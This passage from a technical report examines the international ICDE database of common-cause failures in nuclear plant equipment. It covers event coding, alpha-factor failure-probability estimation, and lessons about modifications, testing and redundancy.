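The category can also depend on how the coder defines the exposed population. If two engines fail and the other two are undamaged, the vector is CCWW and the event is a partial CCF. If the undamaged pair took their air from the far side of the building, however, a coder could reasonably leave them out as never exposed. The vector would then be CC and the event a complete CCF, which the manual defines as the failure of all exposed components. The diesel report's glossary instead requires all redundant components to fail, so under that definition the event is still partial.

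### Where coding goes wrong

Plant reports often leave out facts that the coder needs. The detection method is unknown for 52 of the 224 diesel events, including 7 of the 23 complete CCFs. Even when a report gives a cause, the plant usually has not done a full formal root cause analysis.

Some of the manual's default rules for vague reports make an event look more severe, and others less. If the description of a failure is vague, the coder enters C, to be conservative. If the report contains no information about causes, the shared cause factor is High. But a component counts as working unless there is some sign of impairment. A plant that wrote only that dust had damaged its four generators might therefore get CCCC, while one that described two ruined engines and didn't mention the others would get CCWW, even if the damage at both plants was the same.

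Coding is also difficult because most failure reports give both an immediate and an underlying cause. Under the manual's rules, coders choose the cause that the components shared or, if they shared all the causes, the one that is easiest to identify. This makes coding faster and probably more consistent, but it tends to favour immediate causes over underlying ones, even though the field is supposed to record the most basic reason for the failure.

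At one site with two reactors, a wrong wiring diagram led to wiring errors that raised the voltage of every diesel generator above its intended range. The root cause was coded as a design fault (D) because of the diagram. Analysts who later reviewed the event attributed it to insufficient qualification or work control, presumably because somebody should have caught the error. Both classifications are defensible, but the remedies would differ. The same analysts chose insufficient qualification or work control for an event in which a large school of fish clogged the generators' heat exchangers, which seems harder to defend.

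Countries report minor impairments differently, and this affects which events reach the coder. Coordinators find most diesel events in the reports that operators send to regulators. Some also search plants' maintenance databases and have found events they would otherwise have missed, but the diesel report calls this work "rather resource intensive". A country that relies on operators' reports will probably find most of its complete failures but miss many of its incipient ones. It will seem to have fewer events than other countries, with a higher proportion of severe ones.

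Analysts also change their minds about individual cases. One of the 23 complete diesel CCFs turned out to be two events in neighbouring units, each with one failed generator and one working. Neither was a complete CCF, but the diesel report still counts the case as one in its main tables. For another event, which happened during extensive plant modifications, the same report acknowledges that the code for human actions is questionable. It adds, correctly, that moving one event makes no difference to the conclusions. However, the manual calls for only one coding of each event, so outsiders can't tell how often two analysts would disagree.

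### How members check the codes

The reviews by each country and by the operating agent can catch a missing date or an impossible code, but they are less likely to show that a coder has misread an event. To find misreadings, ICDE relies mainly on a second stage called failure analysis, in which analysts from the member countries reread the written descriptions at workshops.

The analysts first describe the failure mechanism, preferably in one sentence. One description is roughly that vibration in the generator rooms cracked many relay sockets, and the diesels' load control failed. The analysts then assign the mechanism to a category. There are six categories for diesels, including engine damage, electrical failures and problems with supporting systems like cooling and fuel. If one fault led to another, the analysts choose the first or most important.

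They also choose one of six failure causes. Three are deficiencies in operation: poor maintenance or test procedures (O1), too little attention to ageing parts (O2), and insufficient qualification or work control (O3). The other three are deficiencies in hardware design (D), construction or manufacturing (C/M), and design modifications (D-MOD). They base the choice on both the root cause and the coupling factor, since the root cause alone doesn't explain why several components failed. The coordinator's original codes remain in the record alongside the new ones.

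In the second stage, the workshops put 94 of the 224 diesel events under deficiencies in operation, whereas the coordinators had put 69 under human actions, procedures or maintenance. Among the 39 complete and partial CCFs, the figure rose from 19 to 26. Most of the increase doesn't necessarily mean the coordinators were wrong. They could choose codes such as environmental stress or an internal fault, which point to neither operation nor design, while the workshops had to choose one or the other. Still, the estimate of how often people running the plant caused diesel failures depends on the set of codes.

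The workshops are not fully independent of the original coding. In the 2013 workshop on 142 diesel events, the organisers formed eleven groups and let countries analyse their own events as far as possible. A country's own experts can read the original reports and may know the plant, but they may also repeat the interpretation that they or their colleagues reached the first time. The groups ran out of time, and the operating agent analysed 43 of the events (30 percent) afterwards.

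The NEA's summary advises analysts to code events even when information is sparse, while remembering that more detail might have led to a different code. In the original record, a coder unsure between two root causes has to choose one and can explain the doubt only in an optional comment. Grading root causes by certainty, as analysts did for weaknesses in safety culture, would let them separate well-documented causes from guesses.

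## Turning pooled events into failure probabilities

A coded event shows that a shared cause damaged certain generators at one plant. A PSA analyst needs the probability that all the generators at another plant will be unavailable when needed in an accident. To estimate that probability from coded events, analysts must also know how long countries observed the equipment, how often components failed individually, and how the plants tested them.

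### What countries record besides events

Each observed population in ICDE has start and end dates that mark the period for which the country has searched its files. The database adds up these periods across all plants and countries to get the group-years.

The completeness statement that every participant signs has to be true for the dates as well as the events. If a country extends its pump data from 2015 to 2020 but searches only some of the maintenance files for those five years, its pumps will seem to have improved. The NEA's summary of phase VIII lists this check first among its precautions for anyone who calculates with the data.

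Countries must also enter the number of independent failures and update it whenever they move the end date. A coordinator who has no actual count can use a formula in the OECD Nuclear Energy Agency's coding manual. For failures to start, the formula multiplies a generic failure probability by the number of components and the number of tests, and it can add an allowance for failures that develop while the equipment stands idle. For example, four generators tested every four weeks make 520 test starts in ten years. At one failure per 100 starts, the formula gives 5.2 independent failures, regardless of how many the plant actually had. The coordinator also has to state how uncertain the generic probability is.

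The group record also gives the interval between tests and the test scheme. A plant may test its generators one at a time, spread over the interval (staggered testing), or all in one session (non-staggered testing). The same list of failures leads to quite different probabilities under the two schemes.

### Rates from the March 2026 table

The simplest estimate divides the number of events by the number of group-years. The first four columns of figures below come from Chatri and colleagues and show the database as of 30 March 2026. The last two are calculated by division.

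| Component type | Events | Complete CCFs | Partial CCFs | Group-years | Events per 100 group-years | Group-years per complete CCF |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Centrifugal pumps | 460 | 48 | 44 | 40,242 | 1.1 | 840 |
| Diesel generators | 394 | 36 | 21 | 7,259 | 5.4 | 200 |
| Safety and relief valves | 306 | 22 | 44 | 17,437 | 1.8 | 790 |
| Motor-operated valves | 200 | 10 | 37 | 32,497 | 0.6 | 3,200 |
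| Control rod drive assemblies | 189 | 4 | 27 | 7,780 | 2.4 | 1,900 |
| Level measurement | 178 | 10 | 32 | 11,620 | 1.5 | 1,200 |
| Check valves | 124 | 15 | 26 | 25,048 | 0.5 | 1,700 |
| Breakers | 121 | 7 | 29 | 26,467 | 0.5 | 3,800 |
| Batteries | 94 | 5 | 2 | 6,363 | 1.5 | 1,300 |
| Heat exchangers | 59 | 4 | 1 | 16,997 | 0.3 | 4,200 |
| Fans | 33 | 4 | 0 | 13,366 | 0.2 | 3,300 |
| Main steam isolation valves | 14 | 1 | 4 | 3,885 | 0.4 | 3,900 |
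| Cross-component events | 9 | 0 | 0 | 0 | – | – |
| Inverters | 6 | 2 | 0 | 407 | 1.5 | 200 |
| All types, including digital control | 2,197 | 173 | 267 | 209,430 | 1.0 | 1,200 |

Diesel generators had 36 complete CCFs in 7,259 group-years, or about one every 200 group-years. If such failures occur at random, the true rate is probably between one in 145 and one in 290. Inverters, which turn battery current into alternating current, appear to have the same rate, but that estimate is based on two failures, and the true rate could be from one in 56 to one in 1,700. Cross-component events, in which one cause affects several groups at once, have no group-years, so nobody can calculate a rate for them.

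A PSA usually needs the probability of failure at the moment of demand, which for standby equipment depends on testing. If a shared cause disables all the generators, they stay disabled until the next test, which is half a test interval away on average. With monthly tests of the whole group, the chance that every generator is disabled at a random moment is 1/200 per year times 1/24 of a year, or about 2 in 10,000. A plant with two generators that tests them alternately, one every two weeks, would find the fault in half the time, so the chance would be about 1 in 10,000.

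Rates of complete CCFs are hard to compare across component types because the groups differ in size. Pumps mostly come in groups of two to four. A reactor has dozens of control rods, and few causes disable all of them, which is probably why the rods have 189 events but only four complete failures. The published table doesn't separate the group-years by group size, so outsiders can't tell how much more often both generators in a group of two fail together than all four in a group of four.

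Some published summary figures also need care. The NEA's phase VIII summary gives a general frequency of 0.015 events per group-year, but *Recent Insights from the International Common Cause Failure Data Exchange (ICDE) Project* (Chatri, Johanson et al., 2022) lists 201,533 group-years for the same 2,068 events, which gives 0.010. The higher figure is probably left over from an earlier edition. The count of partial CCFs looks out of date too. From March 2022 to March 2026 the database gained 129 events, including 13 complete CCFs, but the partial count stayed the same for every type of component. At the earlier ratio of partial to complete CCFs, there should have been about 22 new partial ones.

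A single rate also hides changes over time. ICDE recorded 50 battery events in 1,779 group-years from 1995 to 1999, or 2.8 per 100 group-years. In the next five years it recorded 2 events in 943 group-years, or 0.2 per 100. The average over the whole period is about 1.4, which is not close to either rate. The records since 2000 would give a better estimate for a plant running today, but they contain only eight battery events up to 2019.

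### The alpha-factor model

Most risk studies in the United States use proportions instead of rates. Ma and colleagues define the alpha factor α_k for a group of m components as

α_k = n_k / (n_1 + n_2 + … + n_m)

where n_k is the number of failure events in which exactly k components failed from the same cause. The alpha factors for a group add up to 1. Analysts combine them with Q_t, the total probability that any one component fails, whatever the cause. They can usually estimate Q_t fairly well, because single failures are common.

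From these two inputs analysts calculate Q_k, the probability that a shared cause disables one particular set of k components and leaves the others working. The right formula depends on the test scheme. Degonish (2026), in *Developing a Subset of Staggered Alpha Factor Parameter Estimates*, gives both:

Staggered testing: Q_k = α_k × Q_t / C(m−1, k−1)

Non-staggered testing: Q_k = k × α_k × Q_t / [C(m−1, k−1) × α_t]

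Here C(m−1, k−1) is the number of ways to pick the other k−1 failed components from the remaining m−1. The term α_t is α_1 + 2α_2 + … + mα_m, the average number of components that fail in an event.

In an invented example, each plant has four generators and uses staggered testing. The records hold 210 failure events, and a generator fails on 2 percent of demands, so Q_t is 0.02.

| Generators that failed together | Events | Alpha factor | Probability for one particular set |
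|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 200 | 0.952 | 190 in 10,000 |
| 2 | 6 | 0.029 | 1.9 in 10,000 |
| 3 | 2 | 0.0095 | 0.63 in 10,000 |
| 4 | 2 | 0.0095 | 1.9 in 10,000 |

The chance that one cause disables all four generators is 2/210 × 0.02, or about 1.9 in 10,000. If the generators failed independently, the chance of losing all four would be 0.02⁴, or 1.6 in 10 million, so shared causes make the loss about 1,200 times as likely. Combinations of separate failures, such as a shared cause disabling three generators while the fourth fails by itself, raise the total only to 1.96 in 10,000.

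The gap is smaller if the plant needs two of its four generators, because it then loses the function when any three fail. That happens about 5 times in 10,000 demands, compared with 0.3 times if the generators failed independently. Assuming independence therefore still understates the risk by a factor of about 16.

With non-staggered testing, the same 210 events give a probability of 7.1 in 10,000 for the loss of all four generators, nearly four times the figure for staggered testing, because there were fewer occasions on which a fourfold failure could have appeared. Under staggered testing, each event shows up as one failed test, and the plant then checks the other generators. If 210 failed tests are 2 percent of the total, there were 10,500 tests. Any of those could have revealed a fourfold failure, and two did. Under non-staggered testing, the events show up as 226 failed generators (200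 + 12 + 6 + 8), which implies 11,300 individual tests at the same 2 percent rate. The plants ran these in sessions of four, so a fourfold failure could have appeared on only 2,825 occasions, and it appeared on two of them.

An analyst therefore has to know how the plants ran their tests, which event records often leave out. Degonish had to infer it for American diesel generators from the plants' operating rules. When one generator is found inoperable, the rules require staff to check the other within 24 hours, which suggests staggered testing with follow-up. ICDE's group records include the testing scheme, although a plant may run different kinds of test on different schedules.

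Degonish calculates a probability of 1.9 in 100,000 that both generators in an American pair fail to start because of a shared cause. The paper's table shows almost the same figure for the non-staggered formula, but that formula gives 3.8 in 100,000, so the table seems to be missing a factor of two. With the factor restored, the single and double failure probabilities add up to Q_t, as they should.

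Alpha factors also depend on the cause. For pairs of motor-driven pumps that fail to start, the average in Ma and colleagues is 0.0107, but it is 0.0152 for design faults, 0.0194 for human error and 0.0347 for environmental causes such as heat or debris. This matters when the NRC assesses an incident in which one pump has failed for a known reason. If debris blocked it, the other pump is about three times as likely to be blocked as the average suggests. Ma and colleagues still prefer alpha factors by type of component for general use, because analysts must pool dissimilar equipment to get enough events for each cause, and the NRC's categories of cause often don't match the fault that inspectors are assessing.

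### Counting partly failed components

The alpha-factor formula requires whole numbers of failed components, but most ICDE events involve components that were only impaired, so analysts assign each component state a probability of failure. The OECD Nuclear Energy Agency's manual lists the NRC's values, which are 1 for complete failure (C), 0.5 for degraded (D), 0.1 for incipient (I) and 0 for working (W). The analyst then calculates the impact vector, which lists the probabilities that none, one, two, three or four components would have failed on a real demand.

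In a group of four diesel generators with the impairment vector CDIW, the first has failed, the second is degraded, the third has an incipient impairment, and the fourth is working. The degraded generator is assigned a failure probability of 0.5 and the incipient one 0.1. The probability that exactly one generator fails is therefore 0.5 × 0.9 = 0.45, and the probability that three fail is 0.5 × 0.1 = 0.05. The remaining 0.50 is the probability that two fail.

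| Impairment vector | None fails | One | Two | Three | Four |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CCCC | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| CDIW | 0 | 0.45 | 0.50 | 0.05 | 0 |
| DDII | 0.2025 | 0.45 | 0.295 | 0.05 | 0.0025 |

The analyst adds up each column over all events to get n_1 to n_4, so the counts are usually not whole numbers. An event like DDII, in which every generator could still do most of its job, counts as 1/400 of a fourfold failure.

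The analyst multiplies these numbers by the shared cause factor and the time factor, each of which is 1 for High, 0.5 for Medium and 0.1 for Low. The analyst then counts the share of the event that this removes as separate single failures.

When severe events are few, just one of these judgements can nearly halve the estimated probability. In the four-generator example, suppose the coder had been less sure that one of the two fourfold failures had a single cause. A shared cause factor of Medium for that event would lower the probability of losing all four generators from 1.9 to 1.4 in 10,000, and a factor of Low would lower it to 1.0.

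For failures to run, the time factor depends on the mission time in the risk study, so the same event can be rated differently in different studies. If two generators break down ten running hours apart, the factor is High for a mission time of 24 hours and Medium for one of eight. According to the manual, analysts may therefore have to reassess the factor before they use an event in a particular study.

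The impact vector also assumes that impaired components fail or survive independently, which is doubtful when they share a cause. Suppose the four-generator records also included three events in which dust had degraded every engine (DDDD). The usual method counts each event as 0.0625 of a fourfold failure, so the three together raise the probability of losing all four generators from 1.9 to 2.1 in 10,000. But equally worn engines facing the same load might well all fail or all survive. Each event would then count as half a fourfold failure, and the probability would be 3.3 in 10,000.

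Chatri and colleagues report that the quantification guidance now in preparation finds no grounds to recommend values other than the NRC's. That is reasonable insofar as using the same weights lets analysts compare their results. But 0.5 and 0.1 look like round numbers chosen by convention, and a careful study would try other values to see how much the result changes.

With so few events, analysts rarely rely on the counts alone. They start with a prior distribution, an estimate based on many kinds of equipment, and update it with the records for the specific component. Degonish uses American failure data through 2020, which Ma and Kvarfordt (2021) document for the NRC in *CCF Parameter Estimations, 2020 Update*. The prior for pairs of components has the same effect as adding about 23 failure events, of which 0.47 disabled both.

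The records show one double failure among about 146 events in which diesels failed to start, which gives an alpha factor of 0.0068. Including the prior raises it to 0.0087. For diesels that start but fail to take up their load, the records contain only 0.17 of a double failure among about 175 events, so the alpha factor is 0.001 from the records alone and 0.0032 with the prior. Roughly three quarters of the shared failures behind the 0.0032 estimate come from the prior, which draws on other equipment as well as diesels.

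### Applying the data to a different plant

Even a correct count can mislead when an analyst uses it for a plant that differs from those in the records. A common mistake is to overlook differences in component boundaries. In ICDE a pump includes its motor and circuit breaker. If a PSA models breakers separately but takes its pump figures from ICDE, it counts breaker failures twice unless the analyst discards the events that began in a breaker. If the PSA's pump includes more than ICDE's, such as a control circuit that also operates valves, the analyst needs a separate estimate for the extra parts.

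A similar mismatch can arise between alpha factors and Q_t. Chatri and colleagues advise caution when the two come from different sources. In the four-generator example, suppose 100 of the 200 single failures were slow starts, which a national reliability handbook doesn't count as failures. The handbook's Q_t would be about 0.0105 instead of 0.02. An analyst who multiplied it by the alpha factor of 2/210 would get a probability of 1.0 in 10,000 for losing all four generators, about half the correct figure. Either definition of failure gives the right answer if the analyst uses it for both numbers.

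ICDE's own rules can push alpha factors the other way. When a country enters a real count of independent failures, it counts only complete ones, but the shared events also include degraded and incipient components at reduced weight. Unless the analyst adjusts for this, shared failures make up too large a share of the total. Differences in reporting thresholds also act through these reduced weights, so they affect the estimates for two or three failures more than the estimate for failure of the whole group.

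Statisticians call the data inhomogeneous when the true event rates differ between groups. Suppose two countries each report 500 group-years of diesel experience, one with 40 events and the other with 10. If their generators were equally reliable, each would have had about 25 events, and chance would almost never produce so large a gap. The pooled rate of 5 events per 100 group-years is too low for the first country's plants and too high for the second's.

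Splitting the data would fix this, but only where there are enough events. If nine countries had equal shares of the 36 complete diesel CCFs, each would have four, and an estimate from four events has an uncertainty of about 50 percent. The NEA therefore advises analysts to divide the data into similar sets, but not so finely that each set has too few events. An analyst who can't divide the data far enough can widen the range around the estimate to allow for the remaining differences.

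The NRC points out that the alpha-factor model assumes every component in a group has the same failure probability. Many American plants have an extra diesel generator for a total loss of power. If analysts use different failure data for it than for the emergency generators, it should generally not be in the same group.

Group size causes the greatest difficulty. Analysts can convert results from a large group to a smaller one by counting combinations. In one 2013 event in the American data, two of four generators failed. A plant with two generators could correspond to any of the six possible pairs of those four. Both generators failed in one pair, only one failed in four pairs, and neither failed in the remaining pair. For a two-generator plant, the event therefore counts as 1/6 of a double failure and 2/3 of a single failure.

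Applying events from a small group of components to a larger one, which analysts call mapping up, requires a guess about components that didn't exist. If both generators at a two-generator plant failed, analysts have to judge whether a third and fourth would have failed too. They would have if the cause was a lethal shock, which disables every component however many there are. In one ICDE event, maintenance work changed the flow in a water intake that several cooling pumps shared, and all of them stopped. Another pump on the same intake would presumably have stopped too. Other causes don't necessarily affect every component. For example, a mechanic who set two valves wrongly might have set the next two correctly, or a colleague might have set them.

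For causes that aren't lethal, analysts assign a probability, ρ, that each additional component would also have failed. *Developing Generic Prior Distributions for Common Cause Failure Alpha Factors*, which reports Idaho National Laboratory's work on the NRC's priors, includes a new process for estimating ρ. Suppose the two fourfold failures in the example had really been double failures at two-generator plants. If both were lethal shocks, the probability of losing four generators stays at 1.9 in 10,000. If ρ is 0.5, each event counts as a quarter of a fourfold failure, and the probability falls to about 0.5 in 10,000. If ρ is 0.2, it falls to less than 0.1 in 10,000, which is 25 times lower than the lethal-shock estimate.

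Chatri and colleagues require any analysis that maps up to assess whether each event involved a lethal shock. The coded fields don't settle this. A vector of CC shows that both generators failed but not whether a third would have survived, so the analyst has to judge from the written description.

### ICDE's trial estimates

ICDE's members began studying how to use the data for quantification in phase VIII. The NEA's summary of that phase mentions a trial with motor-operated valves, pumps, diesels and batteries. Chatri and colleagues report two more recent trials, one for emergency diesel generators and one for centrifugal pumps. Both produced parameters that an analyst could enter in a risk model.

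Both trials confirmed that analysts have to discard some groups and events that don't apply to the plant under study. They also found significant inhomogeneity in some data sets, but the point estimates were close to the published German and Nordic values.

That agreement is weaker evidence because the Nordic C-book relies on ICDE data, and the German collection may overlap with ICDE too, since Germany supplies its experience to the exchange. Chatri and colleagues give no figures, so outsiders can't judge how close the estimates were. Agreement between averages also doesn't resolve the inhomogeneity, because two sources can give similar averages for diesel generators while both are wrong by a factor of several for a particular plant.

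Some countries have used the data for individual plants. *Estimation of the Alpha Factor Parameters for the Emergency Diesel Generators*, a Korea Atomic Energy Research Institute study of Ulchin Unit 3, estimated alpha factors for the reactor's diesels from ICDE data. Until then most Korean risk studies had used generic values, and the institute wanted to meet an American standard that calls for plant-specific information. Pooled foreign events become specific to a plant only after an analyst has decided, event by event, whether the same thing could happen there.

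The forthcoming guidance is mainly for ICDE's members, though Chatri and colleagues expect other analysts could use it too. Analysts outside the project could follow the arithmetic, but without the event descriptions they couldn't decide which events to discard or which shocks were lethal. The project plans further trials with other component types, most of which have far fewer complete failures than diesels and pumps.

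## Drawing lessons for design, maintenance and testing

ICDE's members also study the event records to learn why redundant equipment fails together and what could prevent it. Their component reports each cover one type of equipment. For example, the Nuclear Energy Agency's *Lessons Learnt from Common-Cause Failures of Batteries* (2026) covers 85 battery events from 1980 to 2019. Their topical reports each cover events that share some other feature, such as a recent change to the plant, across many types of equipment.

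### How analysts make a topical study

The Management Board chooses a topic, and analysts then search the database for events that fit. For the Nuclear Energy Agency's *Collection and analysis of common-cause failures due to plant modifications* (2020), they searched about 1,700 events for words such as "modification", "backfit" and "renewal". They dropped the events in which a modification was only the remedy and kept 53 in which it had caused the failure. The agency's *Collection and Analysis of Intersystem Common-Cause Failure Events* (2022) covers failures that affect, or could affect, more than one safety system. Analysts searched about 1,800 events for phrases such as "different system" and "also affected" and, with further suggestions from member countries, arrived at 25 events.

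Experts from the member countries then review the events at a workshop and fill in a form for each one. For the intersystem events, they recorded what linked the systems, how close together staff had found the failures, and whether the reactor was running. As in the diesel workshop, they also asked what had prevented, or could have prevented, all the equipment from failing.

The analysts then count the answers and write a report. The report on the May 2014 workshop on modifications came out in March 2020.

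Many of the findings concern what ICDE calls the CCF root cause, which analysts derive from the event record's codes for cause, coupling factor and corrective action. They assign each code to design, procedures or human actions, and the category with at least two of the three codes becomes the main root cause. The result therefore depends partly on how the plant responded. If a mechanic makes a mistake and the plant rewrites the instructions, the corrective action counts towards procedures. In the modification study, coordinators had coded five events as human actions, but human actions became the main root cause of only two. In the intersystem study, the number fell from three to none.

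### Causes of frequent and severe failures

The table lists the main topical studies. Most of the figures come from the Nuclear Energy Agency's *Summary of Phase VIII of the International Common-Cause Failure Data Exchange Project* (2025), and the safety culture figures come from Chatri and colleagues.

| Topic | Events | Main finding on causes or remedies |
|---|---|---|
| External factors, such as weather and debris | 64 | Harsh environment was the coded cause in 42% |
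| Diesel events that impaired every exposed generator | 142 | Maintenance or testing most often needed improvement (34%) |
| Plant modifications | 53 | Design was the main root cause in 68%, and 12 events were complete CCFs |
| Inadequate testing | 59 | Procedures were the main root cause in 58% |
| Several reactors affected | 87 | Design was the main root cause in nearly 60% |
| Several systems affected | 25 | Design was the main root cause in 72% |
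| Human errors before an accident | 51 | Procedures were the main root cause in about 74% |
| Weak safety culture | 142 | Poor work planning was the most common weakness |

Across all types of equipment, almost 60 percent of complete CCFs involved human failure, according to the Nuclear Energy Agency. Human failure includes inadequate procedures, insufficient maintenance, and mistakes by staff or contractors. The agency doesn't give a corresponding percentage for milder events, so the figure alone doesn't show that human failure is more common in severe ones.

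Design errors are the most frequent cause of the recorded diesel events, but 28 percent of the events that the workshops attributed to operation were complete or partial common-cause failures, compared with 10 percent of the rest. With the coordinators' original codes, the shares are 28 and 13 percent, so the difference doesn't depend on the workshops' reclassification.

The same pattern appears in the intersystem study, but the evidence there is more limited. The Nuclear Energy Agency reports that design was the main root cause overall, while procedures dominated the more severe events, meaning complete CCFs and complete impairments. Procedures were the main root cause in four of these eight events and design in three. The modification study instead defined severe events as complete and partial CCFs. Under that definition, five intersystem events were severe, and design led procedures by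 three to two.

The difference probably comes from how the faults develop. A design weakness is usually present in every generator from the start, but it wears them out at different speeds. If a cooling pipe vibrates too much, it will crack on one engine first, and staff who find the crack will check the others. Design faults that disable equipment immediately tend to show up in the tests before a plant starts operating. But a crew following a wrong procedure can disable every pump in one afternoon, and the fault may stay hidden until somebody tries to start them.

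This would also explain why modifications are an exception. A modification can introduce a new design fault into every train (parallel set of safety equipment) long after the plant's original tests. Design was the main root cause in 8 of the 12 complete CCFs that followed modifications, about the same share as in the milder events.

### Modifications, tests and human error

About 23 percent of the modification events were complete CCFs (the NEA also gives 22), compared with about 9 percent of the whole database at the time and 8 percent now. If modifications were no worse than other causes, a sample of 53 would contain about five complete CCFs, and chance would produce 12 or more only about once in 400 samples. However, the keyword search may exaggerate the difference, because plants investigate total failures more thoroughly than mild ones, and longer reports are more likely to mention a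 recent change to the equipment.

In one of the 12 cases, engineers added an interlock so that staff could test the emergency shutdown system without shutting the reactor down. Errors accumulated during the design work, and the final version disabled the emergency shutdown function. The fault persisted for more than two years.

Changes to instrumentation and control were the most common type of modification among the severe events. Control equipment also stands out in the diesel data, where its failures are more likely than other kinds to disable several generators. The most common diesel problems are in supporting systems such as cooling water and fuel. These can often develop gradually, whereas a wrong setting on a protective relay can stop every engine as soon as it starts.

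The Nuclear Energy Agency's *Provision Against Common-Cause Failures by Improving Testing* covers 59 events in which routine tests had missed a fault. Analysts found problems with what the tests covered, how staff performed them, and how staff checked afterwards that the equipment worked. Poor quality assurance of the test procedures was the most common problem. The analysts attributed none of the events to tests being too far apart.

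Both main findings of this study follow partly from how analysts selected the events. One search rule selected events that coordinators had coded as procedure inadequacy and that plants had corrected with better procedures or test policies, so procedures were almost certain to rank high. Another selected faults that had lasted longer than the interval between tests. At least one scheduled test had probably missed each of these faults, and more frequent tests of the same kind would probably have missed them too.

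The study therefore gives plants little reason to test less often. Test intervals clearly matter for faults that tests can detect, such as slow wear. In the intersystem study, experts recommended better test intervals after damping parts aged in several breakers of the same design.

The 51 human errors all happened before any accident began. For example, staff left equipment misaligned or set an instrument wrongly, so that equipment would have failed in an emergency. Most of the errors came from maintenance, followed by testing. About 55 percent stayed hidden for months or for an unknown time, and eight came to light only when the plant needed the equipment. All 51 were complete CCFs, so this sample can't show whether human errors cause more severe failures than other faults.

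The 142 safety-culture events make up about 7 percent of the database. Analysts compared each event with a model of good safety culture and noted which features seemed to be missing. Work planning was the most common, followed by individual responsibility and a questioning attitude. They weighted each weakness from 0.1 to 1 by how certain they were of it, then added the weights to score the event. About 100 events scored above 0.7, and 12 scored above 3.2, which requires at least four separate weaknesses.

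Because the weights are added together, ten faint hints (10 × 0.1) count as much as one explicit statement, so a long report can score higher than a short one about an equally careless plant. Chatri and colleagues also note that analysts would have to see a systematic pattern before confidently blaming a rare single event on safety culture. Pumps account for about a third of these events but 21 percent of the database, perhaps because they are more exposed to careless work, or perhaps simply because their records contain more detail.

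Analysts are now studying ageing, using a sample limited to 85 events to keep it manageable. In the preliminary results, mechanical ageing is the most common kind and diesels are the most affected component.

### Failures that spread between reactors and systems

Some shared causes reach beyond a single group of components and affect several reactors on the same site. The Nuclear Energy Agency's *Collection and Analysis of Multi-Unit Common-Cause Failure Events* (2022) covers 87 such events, 57 of which had an internal link between the reactors. The link was identical design in 27 of these and organisational matters, mainly test and maintenance procedures, in 17. At one site with two reactors, an engineer's incorrect judgement led to wrong settings for the safety and relief valves. Staff applied the same maintenance to all the valves, and a whole group of them failed at each reactor.

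Another 14 events had an external link, and in ten of these the reactors shared structures such as a water intake. Four of those ten were complete CCFs, compared with five of the study's other 77 events. Identical design links reactors more often, but a blocked intake is much more likely to disable everything that depends on it.

The Nuclear Energy Agency's *Operational Experience on Common-Cause Failures due to External Environmental Factors* reports that mussels and other marine growth usually build up slowly in water intakes, so staff can catch the buildup by monitoring flow and temperature. Plants can also fit equipment that flushes the intakes backwards. Heavy debris is harder to stop, even with better strainers. The records contain no failures from earthquakes, only one suspected weakness, but this is weak evidence about the danger because strong earthquakes at nuclear plants are rare.

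The 25 intersystem events make up about 1.4 percent of the database, but only 11 of them affected several systems at about the same time. In four others, similar faults appeared in different systems at different times. In another four, the fault could have spread but didn't. The remaining six affected several groups within a single system.

One of the 11 involved a type of breaker that plants used in several systems. A mechanical problem made it bounce when it closed, which tripped the pump it supplied. In another, staff heard an unusual noise during a routine test and found mixtures of incompatible greases in the bearings of pumps from two systems, one that injects water into the reactor and one that sprays water inside the containment building. They found the problem before the pumps failed.

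Three of the 25 events were complete CCFs, out of 162 complete CCFs in the database at the time. From this, the NEA derives an intersystem beta factor of about 0.02, meaning that a shared cause that disables one whole group has roughly a 2 percent chance of also disabling equipment in another system. Because the estimate is based on only three events, the true figure could be anywhere from about 0.4 to 5 percent. The search may also have missed events whose descriptions didn't contain the right words.

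### Defences that the studies recommend

The Nuclear Energy Agency advises plants to modify one train at a time if possible, changing the first during an annual outage and testing and maintaining it for a year before changing the others. This seems a good rule, but it wouldn't catch every fault. Analysts could tell how long the fault had lasted in 37 of the 53 modification events. In 25 of those, the fault was found within about a year, so a one-year gap might have caught about two thirds of the 37, though it would have missed the disabled shutdown system.

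The first batch also has to be small. At one plant, staff replaced four of the six level transmitters but kept the calibration values for the old ones. The four miscalibrated transmitters were enough to activate the plant's automatic depressurisation system, even though the two remaining old ones were unaffected.

Another defence is to have different crews work on redundant equipment, so that one person's mistake doesn't affect all of it. Chatri and colleagues recommend this, and experts suggested it after a plant failed to apply a change in control logic to a group of motor-operated valves. Because of this omission, which a second crew might have noticed, the containment would not have isolated properly during shutdown.

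But two crews can make the same mistake if they follow the same wrong instructions. Across the modification and intersystem studies, coordinators gave a shared maintenance or test procedure as the coupling factor 12 times and shared maintenance staff only twice. Better procedures would therefore probably prevent more failures than separate crews, though a second crew may spot an error in the instructions.

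Plants should also verify that equipment works after any maintenance, test or modification, using checks that resemble real use. At one plant, staff replaced both level transmitters on a tank without updating the calibration procedure, and the new ones couldn't measure the level correctly. The functional test missed the fault because it only simulated draining the tank. Experts concluded that actually draining the tank could have prevented the event.

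Finally, plants can use different designs, but the differences have to extend to the components. Two pumps from different manufacturers can still depend on the same type of breaker, yet a normal risk study may treat the pumps as independent. After the problem with bouncing breakers, experts suggested using several types of breaker or a better breaker design.

Plants rarely choose diversity as a corrective action. They added it in 3 of the 53 modification events and in none of the 25 intersystem events, where they mostly changed the design or their maintenance practices. They may have good reason to avoid it, since two types of breaker need two sets of spare parts and instructions, which staff could confuse.

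### Whether the insights needed pooling

The Nuclear Energy Agency argues that only pooled data could have shown that most of the complete CCFs came from human action in operation or design rather than from manufacturing. This is convincing for small countries. Even if human failure causes 60 percent of complete CCFs, a country with four on record has slightly less than an even chance of finding it in most of them.

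The claim is too strong for the United States, which could have reached the main conclusion from its own data. American plants had 25 complete CCFs between 1997 and 2001, from which an analyst would probably have estimated the share involving human failure at between 50 and 70 percent. That is enough to show that human failure matters, though pooling makes the estimate more precise.

The finding about manufacturing depends on the workshops as well as on the number of events, because the coordinators' codes combine design and manufacture and only the workshops separate them. A country with enough records of its own could have made the same distinction.

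Pooling matters most for rare kinds of event. If the 25 intersystem events had been spread evenly over 12 countries, each country would have had about two, and most would have had no complete ones. But one good description is enough for some lessons. An engineer can learn from the account of the tank that nobody drained without knowing how often such failures happen. Countries can also share such accounts through the IRS.

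### What the studies cannot show

Analysts select events that went wrong and have no comparison group of cases that went well. The 12 complete CCFs after modifications don't show how dangerous a modification is, because ICDE doesn't count successful modifications. About one in 80 led to a complete CCF if the plants made 1,000 modifications to redundant equipment, but only about one in 8,000 if they made 100,000. To know whether a defence such as separate crews helps, analysts would likewise have to compare failure rates at plants that use it with rates at similar plants that don't.

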